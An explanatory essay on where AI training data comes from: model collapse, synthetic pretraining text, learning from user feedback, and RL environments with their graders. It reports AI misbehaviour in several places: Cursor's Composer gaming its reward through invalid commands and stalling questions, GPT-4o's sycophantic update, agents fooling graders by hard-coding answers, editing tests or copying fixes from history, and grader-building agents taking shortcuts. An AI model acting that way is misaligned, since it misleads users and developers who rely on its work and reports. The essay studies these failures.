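Rare values disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. In the original distribution, one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, only one in 1.4 million lies that far out.

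The same problem affects rare facts in text. Suppose one page in a collection of n mentions a fact, and a model trained on the collection writes n new pages that mention it just as often on average. The chance that no new page mentions it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. In that case, models trained only on the new pages can't recover the fact. If three of the original pages had mentioned it, the chance of losing it would be about 5%.

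*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this effect widely known under the name model collapse. The paper distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the research and describes demonstrations in language models, image generators and simple statistical models.

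Whether this happens depends heavily on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier studies mostly replaced the existing data with each model's output. On the web, new pages are mostly added to the old ones. The team compared the two cases by training language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the team trained a fresh model either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original. The loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

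The normal distribution shows why adding works. Suppose each round adds 100 new numbers to the pool and fits the curve to all of them. In round k the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100k²), which gets closer to 1 as the new numbers make up less and less of the pool. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected variance never falls by more than about 1.6%, even after 100 rounds, when only 1% of the pool is original. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error in a sequence of linear models also has a fixed upper limit when data accumulates. An earlier proof showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when data is replaced.

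Keeping the original data mattered more than having a larger dataset. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues discarded the old data each round but generated enough synthetic data to match the size of the accumulated dataset, models still got worse, though more slowly. However, the "real" data in this experiment was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Training on all the accumulated data also takes more compute each round. When the researchers repeated the test with an image generator trained on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

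Dohmatob and colleagues are more pessimistic. According to *Context Collapse*, they proved that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This need not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the two groups mean different things by collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a mixed dataset with purely human data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from round to round. Errors can stay bounded and still be higher than with human text. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that avoiding collapse does not require a fixed share of real data. When synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, the real share falls toward zero, and the models need not collapse.

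Tests on larger language models have found little damage from moderate amounts of synthetic data. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters stayed within 3% of the baseline when up to 20% of their training data was synthetic. The larger models tolerated about twice as much synthetic data as the smaller ones for the same loss of performance. However, unfiltered English web crawls may already contain more than 20% machine-written text. The successful applications in the study also verified and filtered their synthetic data, which nobody did for the machine-written text on the web.

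Real models also go through few rounds of learning from the previous generation's output. At one round a year, a decade would have only ten. In the example with 100 numbers, 90% of the expected variance would remain after ten rounds, even if each round replaced all the data. Together with the experiments on mixtures, this makes sudden collapse unlikely for a developer that keeps its old crawls. A gradual loss of rare facts, uncommon styles and small languages is more plausible, and an average score on English benchmarks could easily fail to show it.

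### Making training text on purpose

Developers who make synthetic pretraining data usually start from existing pages. In rephrasing, a language model rewrites a page as clear, Wikipedia-style prose or as questions and answers. A cluttered page about bicycle repair might become a short article on how to replace a chain. Developers can also give the model a topic or a few keywords and have it write a textbook chapter with explanations and exercises. A checker can then discard faulty results, for example by running the program that solves a coding exercise.

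Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared training on synthetic text (rephrased web pages and textbooks) with training on ordinary web text. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-Instruct, wrote most of the synthetic text from Common Crawl pages or topics. The researchers then measured each model's loss on other collections of human text.

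Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on the web text it came from. But a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times as fast at the larger data budgets. Training on textbooks alone was clearly worse than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks remained worse.

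The best share of rephrased text was about 30% in most settings. For questions and answers, it fell from around 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often under 5% in the smaller settings. These shares are approximate because the detailed search tested nothing between 20% and 50%, though the main experiments included 33%.

At the 2.2-fold annual growth in demand used earlier, a speed-up of 5 to 10 times would postpone a shortage of human text by two to three years. But Kang and colleagues measured the speed-up against unfiltered Common Crawl, not against a carefully filtered dataset. The gain over filtered data is probably smaller, because rewriting a messy page removes clutter, and developers already remove much of that clutter by filtering.

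Larger models seem to benefit less from machine-written text. With the dataset fixed at 50 billion tokens, the projected advantage of the one-third textbook mixture over pure web text shrank as models grew. Two-thirds rephrased text was slightly better than one-third for larger datasets but slightly worse for larger models. Qin and colleagues' results on paraphrased text also suggest that larger models benefit less.

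Larger models didn't always write better training text either. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each version mixed with web text. The 8-billion-parameter model's rewrites were more useful than the 3-billion-parameter model's. The 70-billion-parameter model's question-and-answer versions were about as useful as those from the 8-billion-parameter model, but its clear-prose versions were consistently worse.

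Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse when they trained on rephrased text, but machine-written textbooks raised the loss in a way that fits the theory of collapse. They tested only one round of training, with models far smaller than the leading ones. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a larger dataset, FinePhrase, with 486 billion synthetic tokens. Its designers tried to avoid collapse by rephrasing existing pages instead of sampling repeatedly from one fixed prompt, and by mixing the results with original web text.

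### Where the new information comes from

A rephrased page can't contain more facts about the world than its source unless the facts come from somewhere else. Information theory states this as an inequality. If W is the state of the world, S the source page and R the rewritten version, then

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; S)

where I measures how much the text reveals about the world. The inequality holds if the rewriter uses nothing except the page. A language model also brings what it learned in its own training, so it may correct an error on the page or add a missing definition.

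A small model trained on the output of a larger one can therefore learn much that wasn't in the source pages. This may explain some of the gains in Kang and colleagues' experiments, since Mistral-Instruct was larger than any of the models they trained on its output. But the results fit better with the source text supplying most of the information and the rewriter making it easier to learn. If copying a stronger model were the main benefit, the 70-billion-parameter rewriter should have helped more than the 8-billion one, and textbooks should have done well, because they get almost all their content from the model that wrote them.

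This distinction matters most to the developers of the strongest models, who have no stronger model to copy. They can still get more out of text they already have, as Kim and colleagues did with their ensemble, which improved through extra computation rather than new facts. Rephrasing text with the strongest models is likely to work in a similar way, helping developers get more out of human text without removing their need for it.

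A checker can add information that was in neither the source nor the model that wrote the text. Suppose a model solves one exercise in five correctly, and a perfect checker keeps only the correct solutions. Each solution kept carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about which of the model's guesses are right. A model trained on those solutions can become better than the one that wrote them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proposes this kind of checking to escape model collapse.

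The benefit of training on machine-written text depends on how well a checker filters out mistakes. If a fifth of a model's solutions are correct, and the checker accepts all of those but also a tenth of the wrong ones, only 71% of the solutions it keeps are correct. Test suites and proof checkers can do far better for programming and mathematics, so they are also useful for grading when models set their own problems in RL. For an essay on medieval trade, the affordable checker is usually another language model, which may make many of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the essay.

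## Learning from the people who use AI systems

The fourth premise is that feedback from users is worth learning from. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on medieval trade may spot a mistake that a second language model would miss, and may complain about it. Goertzel's plan for virtual pets depended on feedback from a crowd of users that never formed, but chatbots now have such a crowd.

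Users provide four kinds of signal. They type text, such as questions, pasted documents and complaints. Some rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick the better of two answers. Many more react without rating anything, for example by accepting a suggestion, editing it or asking again. Sometimes the outcome shows whether the answer worked, as when a program runs or a tap still leaks after the suggested repair.

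A developer can use the typed text for ordinary next-token prediction. Ratings take an extra step, because a model can't imitate a thumbs-up. In the usual method of learning from human preferences, the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r. The scores of two answers A and B predict how likely a person is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

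Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and RL makes high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers.

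The developer has to decide how to score implicit reactions and outcomes. An accepted suggestion might get a positive score and a rejected one a negative score, and RL can use these scores directly.

### How much users type

OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If each of them typed 500 tokens a week, which is an assumption, the total would be

1.2 billion × 500 × 52 ≈ 31 trillion tokens a year.

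That is nearly as much as Qwen3's training dataset and at least six times the usable text that new pages add to Common Crawl each year.

The assumption of 500 tokens a week seems reasonable. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Opening requests averaged 725 characters, or about 165 tokens, so 500 tokens is about three such requests.

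Far less of this text would be useful. Many people ask the same questions or paste in documents that are already on the web. Their messages contain names, illnesses and business secrets that a model trained on them might reveal to strangers. The messages also contain errors and mostly cover what people want from a chatbot, such as help with writing or code. Most importantly, a question contains little of the knowledge needed to answer it, and a machine wrote the answer in the log.

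Corrections are a smaller but more promising part of what users write. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, and it classified 26.5% as new attempts with feedback, averaging 272 characters, and 1.25% as praise. If all other messages were as long as opening requests, 1.2 billion users typing 500 tokens a week would send about 60 billion corrections a year, or just under 4 trillion tokens.

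The share of corrections is uncertain, because language models are poor at recognizing feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and tested GPT-4o-mini on them. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Developers also need permission to train on users' chats. In 2025, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, while business accounts were exempt by default. If a user who had opted out rated an answer, OpenAI could still train on that whole conversation. Anthropic had generally not trained Claude on consumer chats, but in August 2025 it asked consumers to choose, with the permission setting on by default. It said it would keep users' chats for up to five years if they agreed. Google used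 consumer chats with Gemini unless the user turned off an activity setting, and human reviewers read some of them. The business exemptions probably remove much skilled professional work from the logs available for training.

### Training on real conversations

Training a model to imitate the answers in chat logs can make it much worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B this way on conversations from WildChat. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older models had written the logged answers, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

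Their own method learns from the user's next message instead. The model computes the probability of each token in the logged answer twice, once from the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. The signal for token i is

A_i = log [p(token i | conversation, next message) / p(token i | conversation)]

Suppose a user asks for YES or NO only, the chatbot answers "YES, water is wet," and the user complains. The extra words are less probable given the complaint than without it, so their A_i is negative and training makes the model less likely to produce them. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing.

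The method produced modest gains. After training on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following precise instructions. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, it reached only 50.7% and 84.5%, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding requests fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

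Jin and colleagues reported larger gains, but much of the improvement didn't come from the users' feedback. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite answers that users had complained about and trained it to prefer the rewrites. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 20.9% to 35.2%. In a control experiment, the model wrote new answers without seeing the complaints and still reached 34.7%.

Training on complaints helped more on a test of how well answers suited individual WildChat users. When the models also had a summary of each user's preferences, the model trained on complaints scored 54.9% and the control 47.3%, compared with 31.3% for the original model. Even this result depended on using an existing reward model to discard bad rewrites. Without that filter, the gain over the original model was 2.5 points instead of about 23.

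They also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, using simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong. Human annotators had already located those errors, but real users would have to find them themselves, which is often the hard part.

Liu and colleagues found that training on user feedback can improve a model's answers to some requests and worsen its answers to others. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to WildChat requests that had drawn complaints, then trained a smaller model, Vicuna-7B, on those answers. Letting GPT-4o-mini see the complaints raised Vicuna's score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On a test of longer, more complex requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 Vicuna scored without the extra training. One possible reason is that complaints teach a model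 to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its answers worse when the instructions are already clear.

Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the model for going along with requests it should have refused.

### Products that retrain on their users

Programmers often give clearer signals, because they either keep the code a model suggests or they don't. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor uses this. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

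0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns most by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. RL of this kind needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released updated versions throughout the day. Releasing one and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions, which is useful but doesn't show that the model became much better at writing code.

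Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions on a set of tests. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These improvements are small, and Cursor gave no margins of error. Cursor still did most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments.

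Composer also found ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative score. Cursor fixed this by counting these examples as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of interactions with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

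Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, since people who need working code will complain when they don't get it. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet when people like answers that are bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

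By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial individually had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users can favor agreeable answers. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases.

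A made-up example shows how an extra signal can tip the balance. Suppose the main reward puts an honest answer two points ahead of a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, honesty wins only when

2(1 − w) > 3w

or when w is below 40%. Above that, RL pushes the model toward flattery, even though nobody has changed the main reward.

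OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was badly suited to catching a model that had learned to earn approval.

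OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It kept using ratings, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company never published how much each change had contributed to the problem, so the episode doesn't show that ratings alone caused it.

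### When users can't see the result

Even an honest, careful user can't report a failure they don't know about. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns from such users. Small Qwen3 models attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge accepted. One judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction but never saw the result.

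In a simulated online shop, users knew whether they had received the right product, and a judge inferred success from their replies. The most careful version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with it stayed close to models trained on true outcomes. The advantage then faded, apparently because the judge accepted too few examples. An earlier version counted polite resignation as success, and three of its five models collapsed.

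In a customer-service test, users saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell, for example, whether the agent had changed their booking. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures in which the user had thanked the agent.

The users were simulated and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the 80% may not hold for commercial systems. The underlying problem still applies, because a user's reaction can't contain information the user never had. It gets worse as agents take on work that their users can't easily check. Developers then need the outcome itself, such as the database entry.

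### Whether more users make a better product

If feedback improves a product, a better product attracts more users, and those users provide more feedback, then the largest company could pull steadily ahead. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, analyzed this loop with a model of two competing companies. Customers value company i's product at

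s_i + f_i(min{N_i, N̄_i})

where s_i is its value without any user data, N_i is the number of periods in which the company has served customers, and f_i is the value added by learning from them. Beyond the threshold N̄_i, more data adds nothing.

A company with less data can still win customers from an incumbent. Suppose the incumbent's product is worth 10 plus 3 from learning, and it has reached its threshold. A newcomer's product is worth 12, and one period of customer data would raise that to 14, above the incumbent's 13. The newcomer can win customers by selling at a loss of 1 for one period and then earn 1 in every later period. This pays if it values next period's money at half of today's or more.

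The incumbent's lead lasts if its product is better to begin with, if it can get more value out of data, or if catching up would cost a rival too much. It also depends on whether the product learns from all its users or about each one individually. Google Maps pools data from all drivers to improve traffic predictions for everyone, while a smart thermostat learns one household's habits. Learning about an individual makes it harder for that person to switch, because a rival's product would have to learn their habits from scratch. If a product learns in both ways, customers have a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose, which can protect an incumbent even when its product is free.

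Hagiu and Wright found that forcing an incumbent to share its data can leave customers worse off, because companies that expect such a rule may compete less hard for customers.

In his lecture slides *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) applied the theory to chatbots. He expected significant switching costs for businesses whose customized models improve as employees use them. But he thought public datasets and open-source models would make it harder for a company to build an unassailable position unless it had unique customer data, which is rare.

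The 2026 market fits this fairly well. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled from April 2025 to September 2026, but its large audience didn't keep smaller rivals out of programming. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor's Composer 2.5 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on an index of coding agents when those models used lower reasoning settings. An average task cost $0.44 with Composer's fast mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting, though that compares a cheap setting with a very expensive one.

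Cursor's success could mean that feedback from programmers is more useful than a much larger number of general conversations. It could also come from the simulated environments or from Cursor's engineering, and nobody has published a comparison that separates these causes.

The experiments on conversations suggest that some kinds of learning may require few interactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, and after 50 interactions a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. If real users are as easy to learn from, a rival could match an incumbent's knowledge of a customer's tastes within weeks.

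## Training in virtual environments

A customer may thank an agent for a booking it never made, which gives the developer a misleading signal. In a virtual environment, the developer can check the booking database and score the agent on what it did. The fifth premise is that developers can make good environments in large numbers, with graders that are hard to fool. The seventh is that what an agent learns in these environments improves its performance on other tasks.

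Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026. They define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as files or the state of a simulated website. A task adds a grader and a prompt that gives the model an objective. A replica of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one.

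### One training step

Suppose a repository, which holds a project's code and its history of changes, contains a calendar program. The function that counts the days in February returns 29 for every year divisible by four. This is wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

The environment is an isolated copy of a computer with this repository on it, where the agent can read files, edit them and run commands. The prompt is an instruction to fix the leap-year bug. The grader runs the project's tests, one of which checks that February 1900 has 28 days and currently fails. The score is 1 if that test now passes and every other test still does, and 0 otherwise.

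The training program starts eight fresh copies of the environment, and the model attempts the task once in each. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. In one, it edits the wrong file. In another, it treats every century year as an ordinary year, which breaks the test for 2000. Two attempts succeed.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score R with the rest of the group:

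A = (R − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The update is the same as in the simplest form of RL, but with A in place of the raw score, so tokens in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

Every token in an attempt gets the same A, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the line that fixed the bug. Over many tasks this error partly averages out, because the same detours also turn up in failures. Credit assignment is still crude, though, and becomes more so as attempts get longer.

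### Tasks of the right difficulty

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every A is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight succeed. When a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that G independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At a success rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing both successes and failures, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 64 has only a 6% chance.

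Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70% and move on to harder ones. Some tasks that start at 0% become solvable after the model has trained on easier ones, so including a few makes sense. But a task at 0% may also be impossible, which a developer can check by having a second expert try to solve it without seeing the answer.

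In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in computer-generated environments. Between 24% and 28% of the tasks were never solved during training. The two smaller models could make only about 30 attempts per task on average, and a task with a true success rate of 2% has a better than even chance of going unsolved in 30 attempts. So some of the unsolved tasks were probably hard, and others were broken.

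### What environments and tasks cost

Most of the prices interviewees gave Barber and Denain were between $200 and $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Developers paid four to five times as much for exclusive use as for non-exclusive use.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a replica of an ordinary website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack. A developer can spread this cost over many tasks and reuse the copy for later models. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each.

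Running the attempts can cost more than buying the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the total comes to $2,400. Erdil and colleagues concluded that it makes little sense to save money on the task itself, and predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The early 2026 prices were mostly below that. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it would benefit if developers believed the argument.

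The argument is sound but incomplete. A bad task can waste all 64 attempts, but the customer price may well be higher than the developer's computing cost, and a developer can screen tasks before using them. By the same figures, one trial attempt costs $7.50, and a few would identify many tasks that are too easy.

Money seems to be less of a constraint than quality control. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, while managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors may have a language model write the tasks they are paid to write themselves. A researcher complained that many sellers use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Investors still expect the market to grow. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the company, which builds training environments, raised the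 $40 million from venture funds and from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

### Graders that can be fooled

In the calendar example, an agent could add a line that returns 28 whenever the year is 1900. The failing test would then pass, although the function would still be wrong for 2100. The agent could also edit the test, or look through the repository's history for a later version in which a programmer had already fixed the bug. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned this last trick and searching for a solution online. They consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

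A developer can close loopholes by hiding tests for 1800 and 2100, restoring the original test files before grading and deleting the later history. But the developer first has to think of each one or catch a model using it. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

Hard tasks need especially accurate graders. Suppose a model fixes a bug in 2% of its attempts, and the grader accepts 2% of the failed attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, the grader accepts 200 real solutions and 196 false ones, so nearly half of what training reinforces is wrong. If the model succeeds half the time, the same grader accepts 5,000 real solutions and only 100 false ones. A grader that works well on easy tasks can therefore undermine training on hard ones, where a developer most wants the model to improve.

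Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with three different graders to measure how much the grader matters. Before training, the model scored 53.8% on BFCLv3, a test of whether models call software tools correctly. The score rose to 55.5% when another language model graded the attempts from a record of what the agent did, to 60.0% when a program graded them by comparing the database before and after each attempt, and to 65.9% when the two were combined. The program showed what had changed, and the language model could detect when a fault in the environment had made a good attempt look like a failure.

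Another part of their reward unintentionally taught the model to call tools that didn't fit the request. It penalized any step that didn't use the required format for calling a tool, which discouraged the model from refusing when no suitable tool existed. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3's questions about such cases fell from 76.4% to 70.8%.

Graders are harder to build for work that has no tests to run. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) gives the example of a lawyer, whose arguments no simple scoring program can judge. Even for code, tests miss a lot. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many solutions can pass the same tests, and some are much better designed than others.

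### Environments built by programs

Tasks from experts cost hundreds of dollars each, so developers can buy thousands of them but not millions. Developers have therefore automated as much of the work as they can, starting with code because programmers have already published so many bugs and fixes.

The usual starting point is a pull request, a change that a programmer proposes to a project. Many pull requests fix a reported bug and add a test for it. Removing the fix but keeping the test creates a task like the one in the calendar example, with the bug report as the prompt and the test as the grader. A program can check the task by confirming that the test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code.

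This process rejects most pull requests. According to Kourabi and Patel, the dataset SWE-rebench started with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, less than 5%. Old software often needs particular versions of other software, and a program has to work out which ones. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes better tools for this, which raised the share of environments built successfully from 16.5% to 57.2%. It also warns that a simple check can accept an environment in which the intended tests never ran.

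In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went furthest, building 807,693 environments. They collected 33.3 million pull requests from the code-sharing site GitHub, kept about a million promising ones, and had an AI agent try to build an environment and a grader for each. The agent could switch the code between its broken and fixed states and try again whenever its grader failed to tell them apart. On a separate set of pull requests, this raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

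The agents that built the graders also took shortcuts. Some wrote a grader that searched the source files for the text of the known fix instead of running the program. In the calendar example, it might look for the number 400. Such a grader distinguishes the broken code from the fixed code, but it would reject a correct solution written another way and accept a wrong one that contained the number. When Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to build graders, 85.0% of them distinguished the broken code from the fixed code, but only 77.8% did so without this kind of shortcut. The researchers added a detector that rejected such graders while the agent was still working.

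Even with the detector, some of the finished tasks had vague instructions or tests that didn't match them. Chen and colleagues trained another agent to find these flaws, but it agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. Alibaba applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which then fixed 75.3% of the bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but that score alone doesn't show how much the environments contributed.

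A developer that runs out of pull requests can create more training tasks by adding bugs to working code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, in which a program or a language model adds the bugs and keeps those that break at least one test. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar method for command-line tasks, in which agents break a working system so that other agents can learn to repair it.

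Wang and colleagues used a language model to generate entire applications. From the names of 100 popular websites, the model generated 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, and ten tasks for each. It then wrote a database, the tools an agent would use to read and change it, and code to check the result. Whenever a program crashed, the model received the error message and tried again. Each environment cost about 57 cents on average, or less than six cents per task. The cheapest tasks that Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned cost more than 3,000 times as much.

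These inexpensive environments have many bugs. Two language models inspected 100 of them. One found bugs in 74% of the environments and judged that these made 14.0% of the tasks impossible, while the other found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of the tasks impossible as a result. Wang and colleagues inspected bugs by hand and traced 44% of them to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. However, only about 4% of attempts during training ended in an environment error.

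More elaborate systems use several agents to catch such mistakes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one in which an agent builds the environment and removes anything that could reveal the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task, and an inspector looks for factual errors, unfair tests and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds and adjusts parts that are too easy or too hard, and the task then goes through the checks again.

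*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen et al., 2026) extended this kind of checking to office work. One task is to compare suppliers of shipping cartons. If the files leave out one supplier's freight charge, nobody can do the calculation properly. A trial agent reports the missing charge, and another agent adds it without doing the comparison itself. Another check ensures that repairs don't remove the work the task was supposed to require.

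The largest collections by now contain far more tasks than a team of experts could write. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *Agent-World* (2026) also give counts:

| Work | Size of the collection | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 24,667 coding tasks | GitHub pull requests |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 environments | Generated by an agent |
| *GLM-5* | Over 10,000 coding environments | GitHub pull requests |
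| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Over 100,000 coding environments | Mainly pull requests and other code changes |
| Chen and colleagues | 807,693 coding environments | GitHub pull requests |
| Wang and colleagues | 10,000 tasks in 1,000 environments | Names of 100 websites |
| *Agent-World* | 1,978 environments | Descriptions of real tools, and data from the web |
| Zeng and colleagues | 112,686 office tasks | Occupations, documented skills and real documents |

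These totals show that quantity is no longer the main obstacle, at least for code. They are much weaker evidence of quality, because each team filtered its tasks differently and language models did most of the checking. A loophole that the checking model fails to detect can remain in thousands of environments.

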